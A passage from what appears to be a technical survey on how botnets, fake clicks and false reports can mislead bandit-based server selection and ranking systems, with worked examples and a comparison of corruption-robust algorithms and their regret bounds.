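where q is the malicious share of the traffic and t_R is the average time a genuine flow stays in the sample. From recorded internet traffic, they took a t_R of 8.37 seconds for one block of addresses. They set q at 5.25%.

They then ran 50 simulations of Blink's code on an emulated network with 2,000 genuine flows and 105 malicious ones (5.25% of the genuine flows, or just under 5% of all flows). Malicious flows filled half the sample after an average of 172 seconds according to the graph's caption, but about 200 according to the text. With the same values, the formula gives only about 108 seconds. The exact time is uncertain, but all three figures are less than half of the 8.5 minutes available.

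The attack takes longer when genuine flows stay in the sample longer. Meier and colleagues checked the 20 busiest address blocks in each traffic recording and concluded that their example was typical. They also think a small botnet could produce 5% of the traffic even to very popular destinations. The attacker doesn't need to complete a connection with the destination, and may be able to send the rerouted traffic over a path he controls.

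Blink uses a fixed rule and doesn't learn average rewards, so we can't use the simulation to estimate how many bots an attack on Pytheas would need. The simulation does show that a few well-placed signals can control a system that decides from a small sample of live traffic. The original path still works during the attack, so the signals are false and rerouting is a mistake from the start.

### Bad measurements that are true

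When a botnet floods a server, users' requests really do fail, and the system is right to move those users to another server while the flood lasts. Identifying which reports come from bots would not help, because honest users report the same failures.

Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in *CCLab*, which tests congestion control, the methods that set how fast data is sent. An adversary changed a controller's reading of the minimum round-trip time by up to 50% in one set of tests, and the actual available bandwidth in the other. The table shows the loss in bandwidth use for the three controllers with results from both sets.

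| Controller | False readings | Real bandwidth changes |
|---|---|---|
| Canopy (uses machine learning) | 3% | 7% |
| Orca (uses machine learning) | 8% | 12% |
| TCP Vegas (fixed rules) | 10% | 17% |

The two kinds of interference weren't matched in strength, so the two columns don't show that real bandwidth changes are generally worse than false readings. Chen and colleagues consider the bandwidth changes more realistic and use the false readings mainly to test each controller's sensitivity. They explain that the machine-learning controllers adjusted to the bandwidth more quickly and precisely, which helped them when the changes were real. A system that chooses servers gives up this advantage if it protects itself from false reports by reacting slowly.

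### When to leave a flooded server and when to return

Suppose a service uses whichever server has the higher average share of requests answered in time. It sends 100 requests a second to server 1, which answers 95% of them in time. In earlier measurements, server 2 answered 90%. A botnet then floods server 1 so heavily that it answers none.

If server 1's average covers the hour before the attack and everything since, it is 0.95 × 3,600/(3,600 + t) after t seconds of flooding. This falls below 0.90 after 200 seconds, when 20,000 requests have failed. If the average covers a sliding window of the last five minutes, it is 0.95 × (300 − t)/300, and the service switches after about 16 seconds and 1,600 failures. If it covered the full day before the attack and everything since, the switch would take 80 minutes.

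A short window makes the service more likely to switch servers by chance, because chance affects a small sample more. If the service judged each server by its last ten requests, server 1 would have at least two failures in about 9% of such samples even without an attack. Its average would then be 0.8 or lower, and the service would switch to the worse server. At 100 requests a second, a five-minute window contains 30,000 results, so chance alone would almost never cause a switch.

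A quick switch can also be a mistake when the flood is short. The failures stay in the five-minute window after the attack ends, so the service keeps using server 2 for nearly another five minutes. At 100 requests a second, this causes about 1,400 extra failures. Switching after 16 seconds is therefore worthwhile only if the flood lasts longer than about half a minute, which is impossible to know in advance. Most of the network-layer attacks that Cloudflare blocked lasted less than ten minutes, but a much shorter flood can still cause a switch with either average.

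The service needs new measurements of server 1 before it can switch back. Suppose that after the switch it sends 1% of requests, or one per second, to server 1 as probes. The table shows this example for a flood that lasts ten minutes.

| | Past hour and all later data | Last five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the service leaves server 1 | 200 seconds | 16 seconds |
| Failed requests before it leaves | 20,000 | 1,600 |
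| Time until it returns after the flood ends | 2 hours | Just under 5 minutes |
| Extra failures from returning late | 35,600 | 1,400 |

With the longer average, the service loses more requests by returning late than it lost to the flood before the switch. It returns late because each failed probe was 0.90 below the 90% threshold, while a probe of the recovered server is on average only 0.05 above it, so 18 new probes are needed to offset one failure. The service made 400 failed probes between the switch and the end of the flood, so it needs 7,200 new probes, which take two hours at one a second.

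Without probes, the longer average would never recover, because server 1 would get no requests that could improve it. The sliding window would eventually contain no results for server 1. UCB would then try server 1 again, because it gives untested servers a high priority, but a simpler rule might not. The service could return faster by using separate averages to decide when to leave server 1 and when to go back. If it judged a recovery by the last minute of probes, it would usually be back on server 1 in about a minute, whatever average it had used to leave.

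The probes have to resemble users' requests. Apostolaki and colleagues warn that special test packets may not reflect what ordinary traffic experiences, partly because some internet providers treat them better. An attacker on the path could also treat probes differently from ordinary traffic. Meier and colleagues describe an attack on RON, a network that reroutes its traffic when performance drops, in which the attacker delays or drops only the probes.

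Apostolaki and colleagues' own system, RouteScout, tests paths with small amounts of real traffic. It helps a network at the edge of the internet choose which neighbouring network should carry its outgoing traffic. In one example, RouteScout divides traffic into 3,000 slots and moves one slot to measure the alternative path to a destination. Using real traffic gives more realistic results, but it sends some users over a path that might be bad. A service choosing between servers could reduce the harm by repeating a failed test request on the other server.

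### Overloading the next server

The example assumed that server 2 has room for everyone. Suppose instead that a service has five servers, each at 70% of its capacity, and a botnet floods one. If the service spreads that server's users over the other four, each runs at 87.5% of capacity. If it sends them all to the server with the next-best average, that server's load rises to 140% of capacity and it starts failing too. A bandit algorithm that always picks the server with the best average is especially likely to make this mistake, because its averages describe each server under the load it had before.

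If the botnet floods two of the five servers, the other three receive about 117% of the load they can handle, so even careful balancing can't get every user an answer in time. Users and programs often retry failed requests, and this extra load can keep the service overloaded after the flood ends.

Group decisions can make the move more abrupt, as in Meier and colleagues' attack on CDN sites. RouteScout instead moves traffic one slot at a time and checks for worse performance as it goes. It also adds randomness so that networks using the same system are less likely to move traffic at the same moment. Apostolaki and colleagues intended this to prevent congestion and back-and-forth switching. However, gradual moves would leave more users on a flooded server, so a service needs to move them quickly enough to escape the failure without causing another failure.

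An attacker may not need a large botnet to slow down a chosen server. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Bandwidth Nightmare*, tested 11 CDNs with small requests that exploit how CDNs compress and decompress files. These requests could make the website's own server send over 11 times as much data as the attacker received, and make CDN nodes exchange up to 1,840 times as much.

The attacker can direct these requests at a particular CDN node. For ethical reasons, Lin and colleagues limited their tests to their own websites and a few dozen nodes. They reported the weakness to the CDNs, and some have fixed it. They didn't test a system that learns which server to use, so the effect on such a system is an inference.

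### Pushing traffic away and attracting it

An attacker who can slow servers down has some control over where traffic goes. Apostolaki and colleagues argue that this control is limited in RouteScout. A hostile network on the path can drop or delay packets, but this makes its own performance look worse, so it can only push traffic away. It also can't fake a fast reply from the destination, because a valid reply depends on a number it doesn't know until the destination receives the original packet.

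Apostolaki and colleagues also consider attackers inside the network that runs RouteScout. These attackers could send repeated packets that look like retransmissions, or fake pairs of packets that suggest a long or short delay. But RouteScout assigns flows to paths at random, so such an attacker would add about the same noise to every path. If average loss rises in the same way on each path, their ranking does not change. Apostolaki and colleagues propose limiting the number of flows that RouteScout tracks per address, which would be less effective against a botnet with many infected devices in the network. They argue this only briefly and leave a full analysis to later work.

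The argument that outsiders can only push traffic away applies to a network that interferes with the traffic it carries. If there are only two paths and the attacker can flood the rival one, the traffic pushed off it moves to the attacker's own path. With ten paths, the attacker would have to make every better alternative look worse. That is harder, but because of the number of targets and the capacity of the botnet, not because of how RouteScout measures performance.

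RouteScout's protection also depends on taking its own measurements. *Rogue Cell* (Aizikovich, Mimran and colleagues, 2025) studies a mobile network in which the base stations, or cells, report their own performance. A central controller uses these reports to predict the quality each cell could give a phone, and moves phones between cells accordingly. Different companies may run the cells and be paid for the phones they serve, which would give them a financial reason to exaggerate their cells' performance.

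In the attack, the dishonest cell first trains a copy of the controller's prediction model. It uses the copy to find small changes to its reports that raise the predicted quality, then sends the changed reports to the controller. Aizikovich and colleagues tested this in a simulated network with six cells and 50 moving phones, connected to real open-source controller software. The dishonest cell served 10.61 phones on average, compared with 4.27 when all cells were honest. This is an increase of 148.5%, not 248.5% as the abstract states, because 248.5% is the ratio of the two averages.

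The average number of phones connected to a neighbouring cell fell from 14.34 to 8.21. When two cells cheated at once, it fell to 7.23. Aizikovich and colleagues also built a detector that learns normal reporting patterns from the whole network. It classified reports with 99.2% accuracy, but they tested it in the same simulated setting and only against this attack.

The false reports worked because the controller relied on the cell's own reports before moving a phone. In a bandit system that scores each choice by the user's actual experience, a server could attract some traffic with a false claim, but users' bad results would soon lower its score. This protection fails if the attacker also controls some of the clients. In Pytheas, for example, bots in a group could report perfect quality for the server that the attacker wants to promote. RouteScout's argument therefore doesn't apply to systems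 that accept reports from servers or from clients that an attacker can infect.

### Servers that fail quickly

A broken server can also attract traffic even when every server reports its load and latency accurately. Suppose a healthy server gets 100 requests a second and takes 0.2 seconds to answer each, so it averages 20 requests in progress. Another server gets requests at the same rate but is so overloaded or badly configured that it rejects every one in 0.002 seconds, so it averages only 0.2 in progress. A load balancer that used only Prequal's two signals, latency and requests in progress, would rate the broken server far better and send it more traffic.

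A learner makes the same mistake if it rewards any reply that arrives within the time limit. If a flood made server 1 reject requests immediately, the server's measured success rate would rise from 95% to 100%, and the service would keep using it. The speed measurements would be accurate, but the replies would be error messages, which don't give users what they need. Counting error messages as failed requests prevents this mistake, and the service would then switch servers as in the earlier example.

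### Attacks timed to the system's reactions

An attacker can cause lasting harm with short bursts of traffic timed to match how long a system takes to adjust. Researchers call these reduction-of-quality attacks because the attacker aims to keep the service degraded without shutting it down. Load balancers are possible targets because each burst can make them move traffic to other servers.

With the five-minute average, for example, a 16-second flood would make the service leave server 1 and stay away for about five minutes after the flood ends. By repeating the flood each time users return, the botnet can keep most requests on server 2 while flooding server 1 only about a twentieth of the time. All requests during the floods fail, and so do 10% of those that go to server 2. In total, about 15% of requests fail, nearly three times the 5% that would fail without an attack.

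Averaging over a longer period reduces the harm but doesn't prevent it. With the same bursts, a service that uses all its past data would stay with server 1, since its average would settle at just over 90%. But every request during a burst would still fail, and close to 10% of all requests would fail, about twice the normal rate. To time the bursts well against the five-minute average, the attacker would have to know the window length and notice when traffic returns. This would be harder if the service randomly varied when it returned.

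Meier and colleagues describe a similar attack on PCC, a congestion-control method that tries sending slightly faster and slightly slower, then chooses the better rate. An attacker on the path drops packets so that both rates seem equally good. PCC repeats the experiment with larger differences, up to 5%, and never settles on a rate. If the attacker did this to many connections to the same destination, the traffic arriving there would rise and fall. As with Pytheas, Meier and colleagues explain how the attack would work but don't report testing it.

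A Yo-Yo attack uses bursts of traffic to exploit automatic scaling, which starts extra servers when demand rises and removes them when it falls. The attacker floods the service until the extra servers are ready, stops until the service removes them, and starts again. Suppose a service has ten servers and a flood makes it add ten more, which take two minutes to start. After the flood stops, the service keeps the extra servers for ten minutes in case demand returns.

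The botnet is active for two minutes of each 12-minute cycle. The service is slow during those two minutes and pays for ten unnecessary servers during the other ten minutes, which raises its average bill by about 83%. Keeping the extra servers for longer would mean fewer slow periods but more spending on idle machines, and removing them sooner would have the opposite effect.

Automatic scaling also changes the service between the time a learning system measures it and the time it uses the measurements, so accurate measurements go out of date. If the system treats each site or CDN as one arm, failures from the first two minutes may make it leave that arm just as the extra servers come into use. If it treats each new server as a separate arm, it starts with no data on that server and may have to start again after every scaling cycle.

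## What corruption-robust algorithms are proved to guarantee

The confidence intervals in UCB and active arm elimination account for random variation in the rewards but not for manipulation. Researchers have designed algorithms that account for both and proved upper bounds on their regret when an adversary changes the rewards by a total of C. The best possible bound depends on whether the designer knows C and whether the adversary acts before or after the algorithm picks an arm.

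### Wider intervals for a known budget

An adversary who changes rewards by a total of C can move the average of n rewards by at most C/n. If the designer knows C, or a safe upper limit on it, the simplest repair is to add that amount to the width of each interval. Lykouris and colleagues use

w = √(log(2KT/δ) / n) + C/n

and prove that active arm elimination with these intervals keeps the best arm with probability at least 1 − δ.

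In the earlier two-arm example, arm A has a mean reward of 0.6 and arm B a mean of 0.5, and an adversary uses a corruption of about 190 to make the algorithm drop A after 317 pulls of each arm. If the designer had set C to 190, the added term alone would be 0.60 at that point, and the algorithm would drop an arm only if the averages differed by about 1.7, which is impossible with rewards between 0 and 1. The algorithm would therefore keep A, genuine rewards would then raise its average, and the algorithm would drop B after about 17,500 pulls of each arm. The loss would be about 1,750 instead of nearly 100,000.

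The wider intervals also slow the algorithm down when nobody attacks. On clean data it now drops B after about 14,500 pulls of each arm instead of 7,900. The proved limit on pulls of the worse arm,

(36 log(2KT/δ) + 6C) / Δ²,

rises from about 71,000 to about 185,000. These limits are far above the calculated figures because the proof leaves a generous margin at each step.

The second term of the limit can be much smaller, because C/n falls below a fixed fraction of the gap once n reaches a multiple of C/Δ, so C/Δ² pulls aren't needed. Lykouris and colleagues mention this in passing, and Wang and colleagues prove that the algorithm drops a worse arm after at most 64 log(2KT/δ)/Δ² + 8C/Δ pulls. (Their lemma has 6 instead of 8, but the proof uses 8.) In the example, this reduces the part due to C from 114,000 pulls to 15,200. Each pull of a worse arm adds Δ to the regret, so the known budget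 adds at most 8C for each such arm, however small the gap is.

The guarantee holds only if total corruption is at most the C that the designer chose. With C set to 190, an adversary who kept turning A's rewards into zeros could still make the algorithm drop A with a total corruption of about 860. Setting C very high to be safe loses more reward even when there is no attack. With C at 10,000, the algorithm would pull B about 244,000 times before dropping it and lose about 24,400 in reward.

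### A race between fast and slow copies

Lykouris and colleagues avoid most of this loss by running two copies of active arm elimination, a fast one with ordinary confidence intervals and a slow one that can withstand corruption.

1. In each round, the algorithm runs the slow copy with probability 1/C and the fast copy otherwise.
2. The chosen copy pulls whichever of its remaining arms it has pulled least, and updates only its own averages.
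3. A copy drops an arm when its intervals separate. If the slow copy drops an arm, the fast copy has to drop it too.
4. If the fast copy has no arms left, it pulls one that the slow copy still has.

The slow copy is used in about one round in C, so on average its data contain at most one unit of corruption. Lykouris and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the amount is at most ln(1/δ) + 3, whatever C is. For δ = 0.01, this bound is 7.6. The slow copy's intervals therefore need only a small extra allowance. This works because the adversary must commit to its changes before the algorithm draws a copy at random.

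On clean data, the fast copy finds the best arm about as quickly as usual, and the regret is of the same order as UCB's. Under attack, the fast copy may drop A and settle on B. When the slow copy later drops B, the fast copy must drop it too, and the algorithm returns to A. In the two-arm example with ten million rounds, the slow copy needs about 11,200 pulls of each arm and runs once every 190 rounds, so the correction comes after about 4.3 million rounds, which would be too late if the horizon were only one million.

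If the designer doesn't know the total corruption C, the algorithm can run about log T copies of itself over T rounds. Each copy, or layer, is half as likely to run in a given round as the one before. A million rounds need 20 layers. If the total corruption is 190, layer 8 runs about once in 256 rounds and meets less than one unit of corruption on average, so it and all slower layers are reliable. When a layer drops an arm, every faster layer drops it too, so the slower layers can correct mistakes by the faster ones, which choose the arm in most rounds.

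With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of this multi-layer race is at most of order

Σₐ [KC log(KT/δ) + log T] · log(KT/δ) / Δₐ,

where the sum covers every arm a except the best and Δₐ is that arm's gap. The part with log T comes from the reliable layers. There are at most log T of them, and each loses about as much as ordinary elimination does.

The part with KC comes from the fast layers that the attack has misled, which can keep pulling a bad arm until the first reliable layer drops it. That layer needs on the order of log(KT/δ)/Δₐ² pulls of the arm, but it may run as rarely as once in 2C rounds and pull that arm in only 1/K of its turns. Meanwhile, the faster layers can pull the arm about KC times as often, adding Δₐ to the regret each time. The remaining logarithm appears because the guarantee holds with high probability and not just on average.

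Lykouris and colleagues also show that they can replace C in each arm's term with a smaller number, the corruption of that arm's rewards or of the best arm's, whichever is larger. If bots attack only the third-best article on a news page, their fake clicks weaken the limit on how often the site shows that article, but not the limits for the others.

On clean data, the race's regret bound is larger than UCB's by one logarithmic factor. The larger weakness is that the bound multiplies the corruption C by the number of arms, two logarithms and 1/Δ. For two articles with a gap Δ of 0.01, each unit of corruption is multiplied by at least 100.

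### Never dropping an arm for good

Gupta and colleagues prove a regret bound in which corruption is an added term rather than a multiplier. Their algorithm, BARBAR, works in increasingly long epochs and never drops an arm permanently.

1. At the start of an epoch, take the estimated gap of each arm from the previous epoch. In the first epoch, set every gap to 1.
2. Plan λ/(estimated gap)² pulls of each arm, where λ is a constant that grows slowly with K, T and 1/δ. An arm with an estimated gap of 0.5 gets 4λ pulls, and one with a gap of 0.1 gets 100λ.
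3. Pull the arms at random, with probabilities in proportion to the planned numbers.
4. Estimate the gaps again from this epoch's rewards alone. In epoch m, raise any estimate below 2⁻ᵐ to that value, so that no arm gets too many pulls too soon.

The name stands for "bad arms get recourse", because even an arm that looks bad gets some pulls in every epoch. To shift an epoch's averages by a given amount, the adversary must use a share of its corruption budget proportional to the epoch's length. The false estimates mainly affect the next epoch, which produces fresh data to replace them.

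With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most of order

KC + Σₐ (log T / Δₐ) · log((K/δ) log T).

A small gap no longer makes the corruption more harmful. In the two-arm example, the term with C is 380 before constants.

With the published constants, the formula for λ gives about 10,600 for two arms, a million rounds and δ = 0.01. BARBAR would then still be pulling both arms equally often at the end, and would lose 50,000 even without an attack. Gupta and colleagues chose the constants to make the proof work, so a service would have to find smaller ones by experiment.

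Gupta and colleagues give an example in which BARBAR actually incurs the factor K in their bound. One arm always pays 1 and the others pay 0. The adversary waits for a late epoch, when BARBAR pulls the good arm almost exclusively, and sets that arm's rewards to 0 for the whole epoch. All the arms now look equally good, so BARBAR schedules many pulls of each. The next epoch is about K times as long as it would have been without the attack, and most of its pulls go to arms that pay 0.

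*A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (Hu and Chen, 2025) remedies this by fixing the length of every epoch in advance. Its algorithm, BARBAT, plans the pulls of the seemingly worse arms as before and gives all the spare rounds to the arm that did best in the previous epoch. The adversary can no longer stretch an epoch, and spoiling one takes about K times as much corruption because each is already long. The regret is at most of order C + Σₐ log²T/Δₐ, plus a term that doesn't depend on T. BARBAT also doesn't need the horizon as an input.

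Hu and Chen say this solves an open problem that Gupta and colleagues posed. But Liu, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits*, credit two earlier algorithms with bounds in which C is also not multiplied by K. BARBAT's clearer contribution is a range of versions for other settings. One updates its choices only a few times in the whole run, as a service does if it processes its click logs in batches. With ten updates over ten million rounds, the bound multiplies C by about 3.5, and the ordinary regret from learning also rises steeply. Another version lets several learners share their results, which divides each learner's regret by the number of learners.

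Gupta and colleagues prove that the factor K can also be removed if the service knows the mean reward of its best arm, or the smallest gap between the best arm and any other. If all the corruption comes at the beginning, ordinary elimination is enough, provided it starts afresh after 1,024 rounds, 2,048 rounds and so on, doubling each time. In the two-arm example, these restarts reduce the loss over a million rounds from nearly 100,000 to about 5,600, which is still about seven times the 790 lost by a single run on clean data. Restarts don't help against an adversary who waits for the last one before attacking.

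### Handling random and adversarial rewards at once

EXP3 can handle any sequence of rewards but learns slowly when the rewards are random. Best-of-both-worlds algorithms are designed for low regret in both cases, without prior information about which one applies. The best-known example is Tsallis-INF, which Zimmert and Seldin published in 2021.

Tsallis-INF picks arms at random and estimates their total rewards in the same way as EXP3, but it turns these totals into probabilities differently. In each round it solves an optimisation problem that balances high estimated reward against a penalty for very uneven probabilities. As a result, an arm's probability is roughly inversely proportional to the square of its shortfall in estimated reward. After t rounds, an arm with gap Δ is picked with a probability of about 1/(Δ²t). For arm B in the example, that is about 1% after 10,000 rounds and 0.01%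 after a million. Over T rounds, the arm is pulled on the order of log(T)/Δ² times, as with UCB. But its probability never reaches zero, so an arm that an attack has pushed down can recover.

Under corruption, the bound for Tsallis-INF depends on which rewards count. If L stands for K log(T)/Δ, the bound is of order

- L + √(CL) for regret on the altered rewards, and
- L + C for regret on the original rewards.

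For the two arms over ten million rounds with a corruption C of 10,000, these bounds come to about 2,100 and 10,300, leaving out constants. The algorithm's original guarantee measures regret using the altered rewards. Liu and colleagues point out that most other work on corruption uses the rewards before they were altered, and that C has to be added to this guarantee before comparing the bounds. Wang and colleagues cite the square-root bound as sometimes better than BARBAR's, but the two bounds are for different kinds of regret.

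The second bound is relevant to fake clicks, and the first to a flooded server. A flood also resembles an adversary that acts before the algorithm chooses, so Tsallis-INF's assumptions fit it fairly well.

Regret compares the algorithm with always using one server, so low regret doesn't mean that the algorithm left the flooded server quickly or returned to it quickly after the flood ended. The square-root bound also covers only the average over runs, where runs that beat any one server used throughout can offset runs with large losses. So a single run can still suffer the loss proportional to C that Lykouris and colleagues proved for algorithms with logarithmic regret, even when regret is measured on the altered rewards.

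The original analysis of Tsallis-INF also assumed a single best arm, which would not hold if two articles tied for most popular. According to Hu and Chen, a 2024 algorithm from the same family by Jin and colleagues does not need this assumption and has a bound of the same order.

Liu and colleagues object mainly to these algorithms' computing time. The optimisation problem cannot be solved exactly in a fixed number of steps, and the required precision grows with the horizon. For ten articles this hardly matters, because the problem reduces to finding one unknown number. It could matter more when the algorithm chooses whole sets of items.

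As an alternative, Liu and colleagues analyse SAMBA, which needs only a few additions and multiplications per round. It stores one probability for each arm and no averages. When an arm other than the current favourite yields a reward, SAMBA raises that arm's probability by a fixed percentage. When the favourite yields a reward, it lowers the other arms' probabilities slightly. With a step size of 0.2, for example, a click on an article that the site shows 1% of the time raises its share to 1.2%, while a click on the favourite lowers that share from 1% to about 0.998%. The larger step after a rare click compensates for how rarely the site shows the article.

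SAMBA doesn't need to know C, and its regret is at most of order K log(T)/Δ + C/Δ. Liu and colleagues call this asymptotically optimal, which is true only if the gap Δ is treated as a constant. At a gap of 0.01, C/Δ is a hundred times the C term in BARBAT's bound. The proof also requires the step size to be smaller than the smallest gap divided by the second-best arm's mean, which is 0.2 for the arms with means 0.6 and 0.5. A service doesn't know this limit before it starts. If it sets the step size too high, the guarantee no longer applies, and if it sets it far too low, the algorithm learns slowly.

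### Losses that no algorithm can avoid

No algorithm can bring the loss much below C on the original rewards. Lykouris and colleagues prove this with an example in which one arm always gives a reward of 1, the other always gives 0, and the adversary makes them look identical for the first C rounds. Algorithms can only guess during those rounds, so every algorithm loses C/2 on average. Knowing C in advance doesn't help, because the algorithm still can't tell which arm is better.

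The same argument applies when the gap is small. To hide the difference between means of 0.6 and 0.5, the adversary turns one in six of A's successes into failures, which uses an average of 0.1 of its budget per round. A budget of 190 therefore lasts about 1,900 rounds. Over those rounds, a learner that guesses loses an average of 0.05 per round, or 95 in total, which is again half the budget.

The bounds for BARBAT and Tsallis-INF multiply C only by a constant, so against an adversary who acts before the algorithm chooses, there is little left to improve except constants and logarithms. A news site using such an algorithm should therefore expect its losses to grow linearly with the number of altered rewards. It avoids the much larger losses seen in attacks on standard algorithms, where altering one reward could lead to the loss of hundreds.

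### When the attacker sees the choice first

Most of these algorithms rely on the assumption that the attacker can't see the algorithm's choice before acting. Zeng and colleagues note that research on defences typically assumes this, while research on attacks gives the attacker more power. Click bots see the article before they click, so they match the stronger attacker in this respect.

In the race between a fast and a slow copy, choosing randomly between them stops helping when the attacker can see which arm is pulled. With two arms, once the fast copy has dropped A, only the slow copy pulls it. An attacker who sees A pulled therefore knows that the slow copy is running, and can save the rest of the budget for those rounds. In the example with a million rounds, a total corruption of about 600 is enough to make both copies drop A, no matter how rarely the slow one runs.

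If the designer knows the attacker's budget C, the simplest defence, elimination with widened intervals, is a good one. It makes no random choices, so its proof holds whether the attacker acts before or after the algorithm chooses. Wang and colleagues show that its regret is at most of order Σₐ log(T)/Δₐ + KC. The KC term can't be improved, because an attacker who acts after the choice can cause a loss of that order in any algorithm.

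The guarantees are much weaker when the attack budget is unknown. Wang and colleagues' first algorithm, PE-WR, eliminates arms in phases that double in length. It starts by assuming a large attack budget and halves the assumed budget each phase. An attacker could save its budget for the late phases, but a mistake there does less harm. Averages over a long phase are hard to move, so if the attacker gets the best arm eliminated, an arm almost as good remains.

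If the assumed budget first falls below the true C in a phase of length ℓ, the best remaining arm is worse than the true best by at most order KC/ℓ. Because the assumed budget halves while the phases double, the rest of the run is at most about C times as long as that phase. Multiplying this length by the gap between the arms gives a loss of order KC². The whole bound is of order √(KT) + KC², ignoring logarithms.

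For the two arms, a million rounds and C = 190, the bounds compare as follows, again without constants.

| Adversary | C known in advance | C unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Acts before the choice | About 520 | About 2,300 (BARBAT) |
| Acts after the choice | About 520 | About 73,600 (PE-WR) |

The highest possible loss in this example is 100,000, so the last figure is a very weak guarantee. Against the stronger attacker, a reliable limit on the budget helps far more than a better algorithm.

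A second method from Wang and colleagues, MS-SE-WR, runs several versions of widened elimination side by side, with assumed budgets of 2, 4, 8 and so on. Another learning algorithm chooses among the versions based on their performance. Depending on which algorithm does the choosing, the regret is at most of order KC√T or √(KC)·T^(2/3). The second bound is useful for larger attacks. Over a million rounds, it is lower than PE-WR's once C exceeds roughly 460. It also grows more slowly than the number of rounds for any C below order T^(2/3), or 10,000 here, while PE-WR's does so only for C below order √T, or 1,000.

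Algorithms that tolerate more corruption lose more on clean data. Wang and colleagues prove that if an algorithm's regret over T rounds with corruption budget C is at most of order T^α + C^β, then β must be at least 1/α. An algorithm that loses about 1,000 in a million clean rounds can withstand budgets up to about 1,000, and one that loses 10,000 might withstand up to 10,000. So when the budget is unknown, an algorithm cannot have logarithmic regret on clean data and also be protected against this attacker. BARBAT and Tsallis-INF achieve both against an adversary who acts before the algorithm chooses.

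Wang and colleagues tested their algorithms in simulations with ten arms, whose mean rewards ran from 0.9 down to 0.45, over 200,000 rounds. They used the attack that Jun and colleagues designed for UCB, with a total budget of 0, 3,000, 6,000 or 9,000. The fast–slow race performed poorly under attack even though it was given the budget, while widened elimination kept its regret growing more slowly than the number of rounds. Among the algorithms that weren't given the budget, the multi-layer race did well without an attack but fell behind at 6,000 and failed at 9,000, where only the versions of MS-SE-WR still kept their regret from growing in proportion to the rounds.

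The theory does not guarantee that last result. With ten arms, 200,000 rounds and C = 9,000, the bound √(KC)·T^(2/3) is about a million, five times the total reward available. The algorithm resisted this particular attack, but a different one with the same budget might defeat it.

Wang and colleagues name both fake clicks on news sites and DDoS attacks on CDN servers as applications, but their definition of regret suits only the fake clicks. It uses the rewards before corruption, so a request that failed because of a flood counts as answered. By that measure, the best choice during a flood is to keep using the flooded server. Widening the confidence intervals makes the same mistake more likely, because the algorithm then reacts more slowly to bad results, including real ones.

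*Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) extends these methods to ranked lists, and *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (2026) extends them to contextual bandits. Because low regret may not protect the other items on a site, the second paper counts unfair decisions as well as regret.

### The guarantees compared

The bounds in the table omit constants and minor terms, and log² T stands for any product of two logarithms. The bounds apply to regret on the original rewards. Sums run over all arms except the best.

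| Algorithm | When the adversary acts | Must C be known? | Regret bound | Cost without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination with widened intervals | Before or after the choice | Yes | Σ log T/Δₐ + KC | The same, including KC for the assumed C |
| Fast–slow race | Before | Yes | KC · Σ log² T/Δₐ | Σ log T/Δₐ |
| Multi-layer race | Before | No | KC · Σ log² T/Δₐ | Σ log² T/Δₐ |
| BARBAR | Before | No | KC + Σ log² T/Δₐ | Σ log² T/Δₐ |
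| BARBAT | Before | No | C + Σ log² T/Δₐ | Σ log² T/Δₐ |
| Tsallis-INF | Before | No | C + K log T/Δ | K log T/Δ |
| SAMBA | Before | No, but the step size depends on the gap | C/Δ + K log T/Δ | K log T/Δ |
| PE-WR | Before or after | No | √(KT) + KC² | √(KT) |
| MS-SE-WR | Before or after | No | KC√T or √(KC) · T^(2/3) | K√T or √K · T^(2/3) |

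## Tests of robust algorithms for ranked lists and personalised choices

The strongest guarantees are for algorithms that choose one arm from a fixed set, but a news site or shop usually has to rank a list of items and adapt it to each reader. One fake click then changes several estimates. Under the cascade model, a fake click on the tenth item also counts as a rejection of the nine above it. If the system predicts clicks from features of the reader, a fake click shifts weights that also affect its predictions for other readers and articles.

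Elimination also works less well here. A shop that displays all its products can only move a bad one down the list. On a news site, the available articles may change from one visit to the next. *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2021) points out that most earlier robust algorithms work by elimination and so don't carry over to contextual bandits, where the set of options changes.

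### Fake users in a product ranking

*Learning Product Rankings Robust to Fake Users* (Golrezaei, Manshadi and colleagues, 2020) studies a shop that ranks N products for T visitors, of whom up to F are fake. A fake user can click on any product in the list, or click on nothing and leave at any point. The shop sees only the click and how far down the visitor looked. Fake users can't change a real customer's click, so their abilities are close to those of a click botnet. Regret counts only real customers' clicks.

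The paper proves that a number of fake users of order log²T can make UCB settle on the wrong ranking. In its example, customers look only at the top product. They always click on product 1, but click on product 2 only half the time. For a million visits, the attack goes as follows:

1. The first 382 visitors are fake and click on nothing.
2. The next 382 are also fake. They click on product 2 when it is on top and never on product 1.
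3. All later visitors are real.

Product 1 collects about 191 zeros in step 1. With the interval widths from the earlier two-arm example, the upper end of its confidence interval is about 0.32, well below product 2's true rate of 0.5. UCB therefore keeps product 2 on top, and the shop loses nearly 500,000 clicks, or more than 600 per fake user. Fake clicks on product 2 would not be enough on their own, because real customers would soon correct an estimate that is too high. The bots also have to be the shop's first 764 visitors.

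If the shop knows F, or a safe upper limit on it, it can use an algorithm called FAR, which delays its conclusions to allow for fake users:

1. Around each product's click rate, place the widened interval that elimination uses for a known C, with F in place of C. Here n counts the visitors who looked at the product.
2. When the intervals of two products separate, record which is better and rank it above the other from then on.
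3. Fill the list from the top. For each place, consider only products that have not lost such a comparison to another product still waiting for a place, and choose the one with the least feedback.

The delay can be long. With ten million visitors and the two articles whose click-through rates are 5% and 4%, FAR needs about 1.4 million views of each article to settle the order when F is 0. When F is 10,000, it needs about 4.5 million views of each, even if there are no fake users.

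FAR's regret is at most of order N²F + Σ log(NT)/Δ, where the sum covers every pair of products. The paper's summary gives this as F + log T, treating N and the gaps Δ as constants. With 100 products and ten million visitors, N²F equals the number of visitors when F is 1,000, so the bound is of little use for larger attacks.

Golrezaei and colleagues propose FORC for the case where F is unknown. It adapts the multi-layer race to rankings. Each level keeps its own record of which products are better and passes its conclusions to all faster levels. The slow levels would take too long on their own, so they also receive some of the faster levels' customer feedback. The regret is at most of order F log T, again treating N and the gaps as constants. In simulations with synthetic data, FORC did better than FAR even though FORC wasn't given F.

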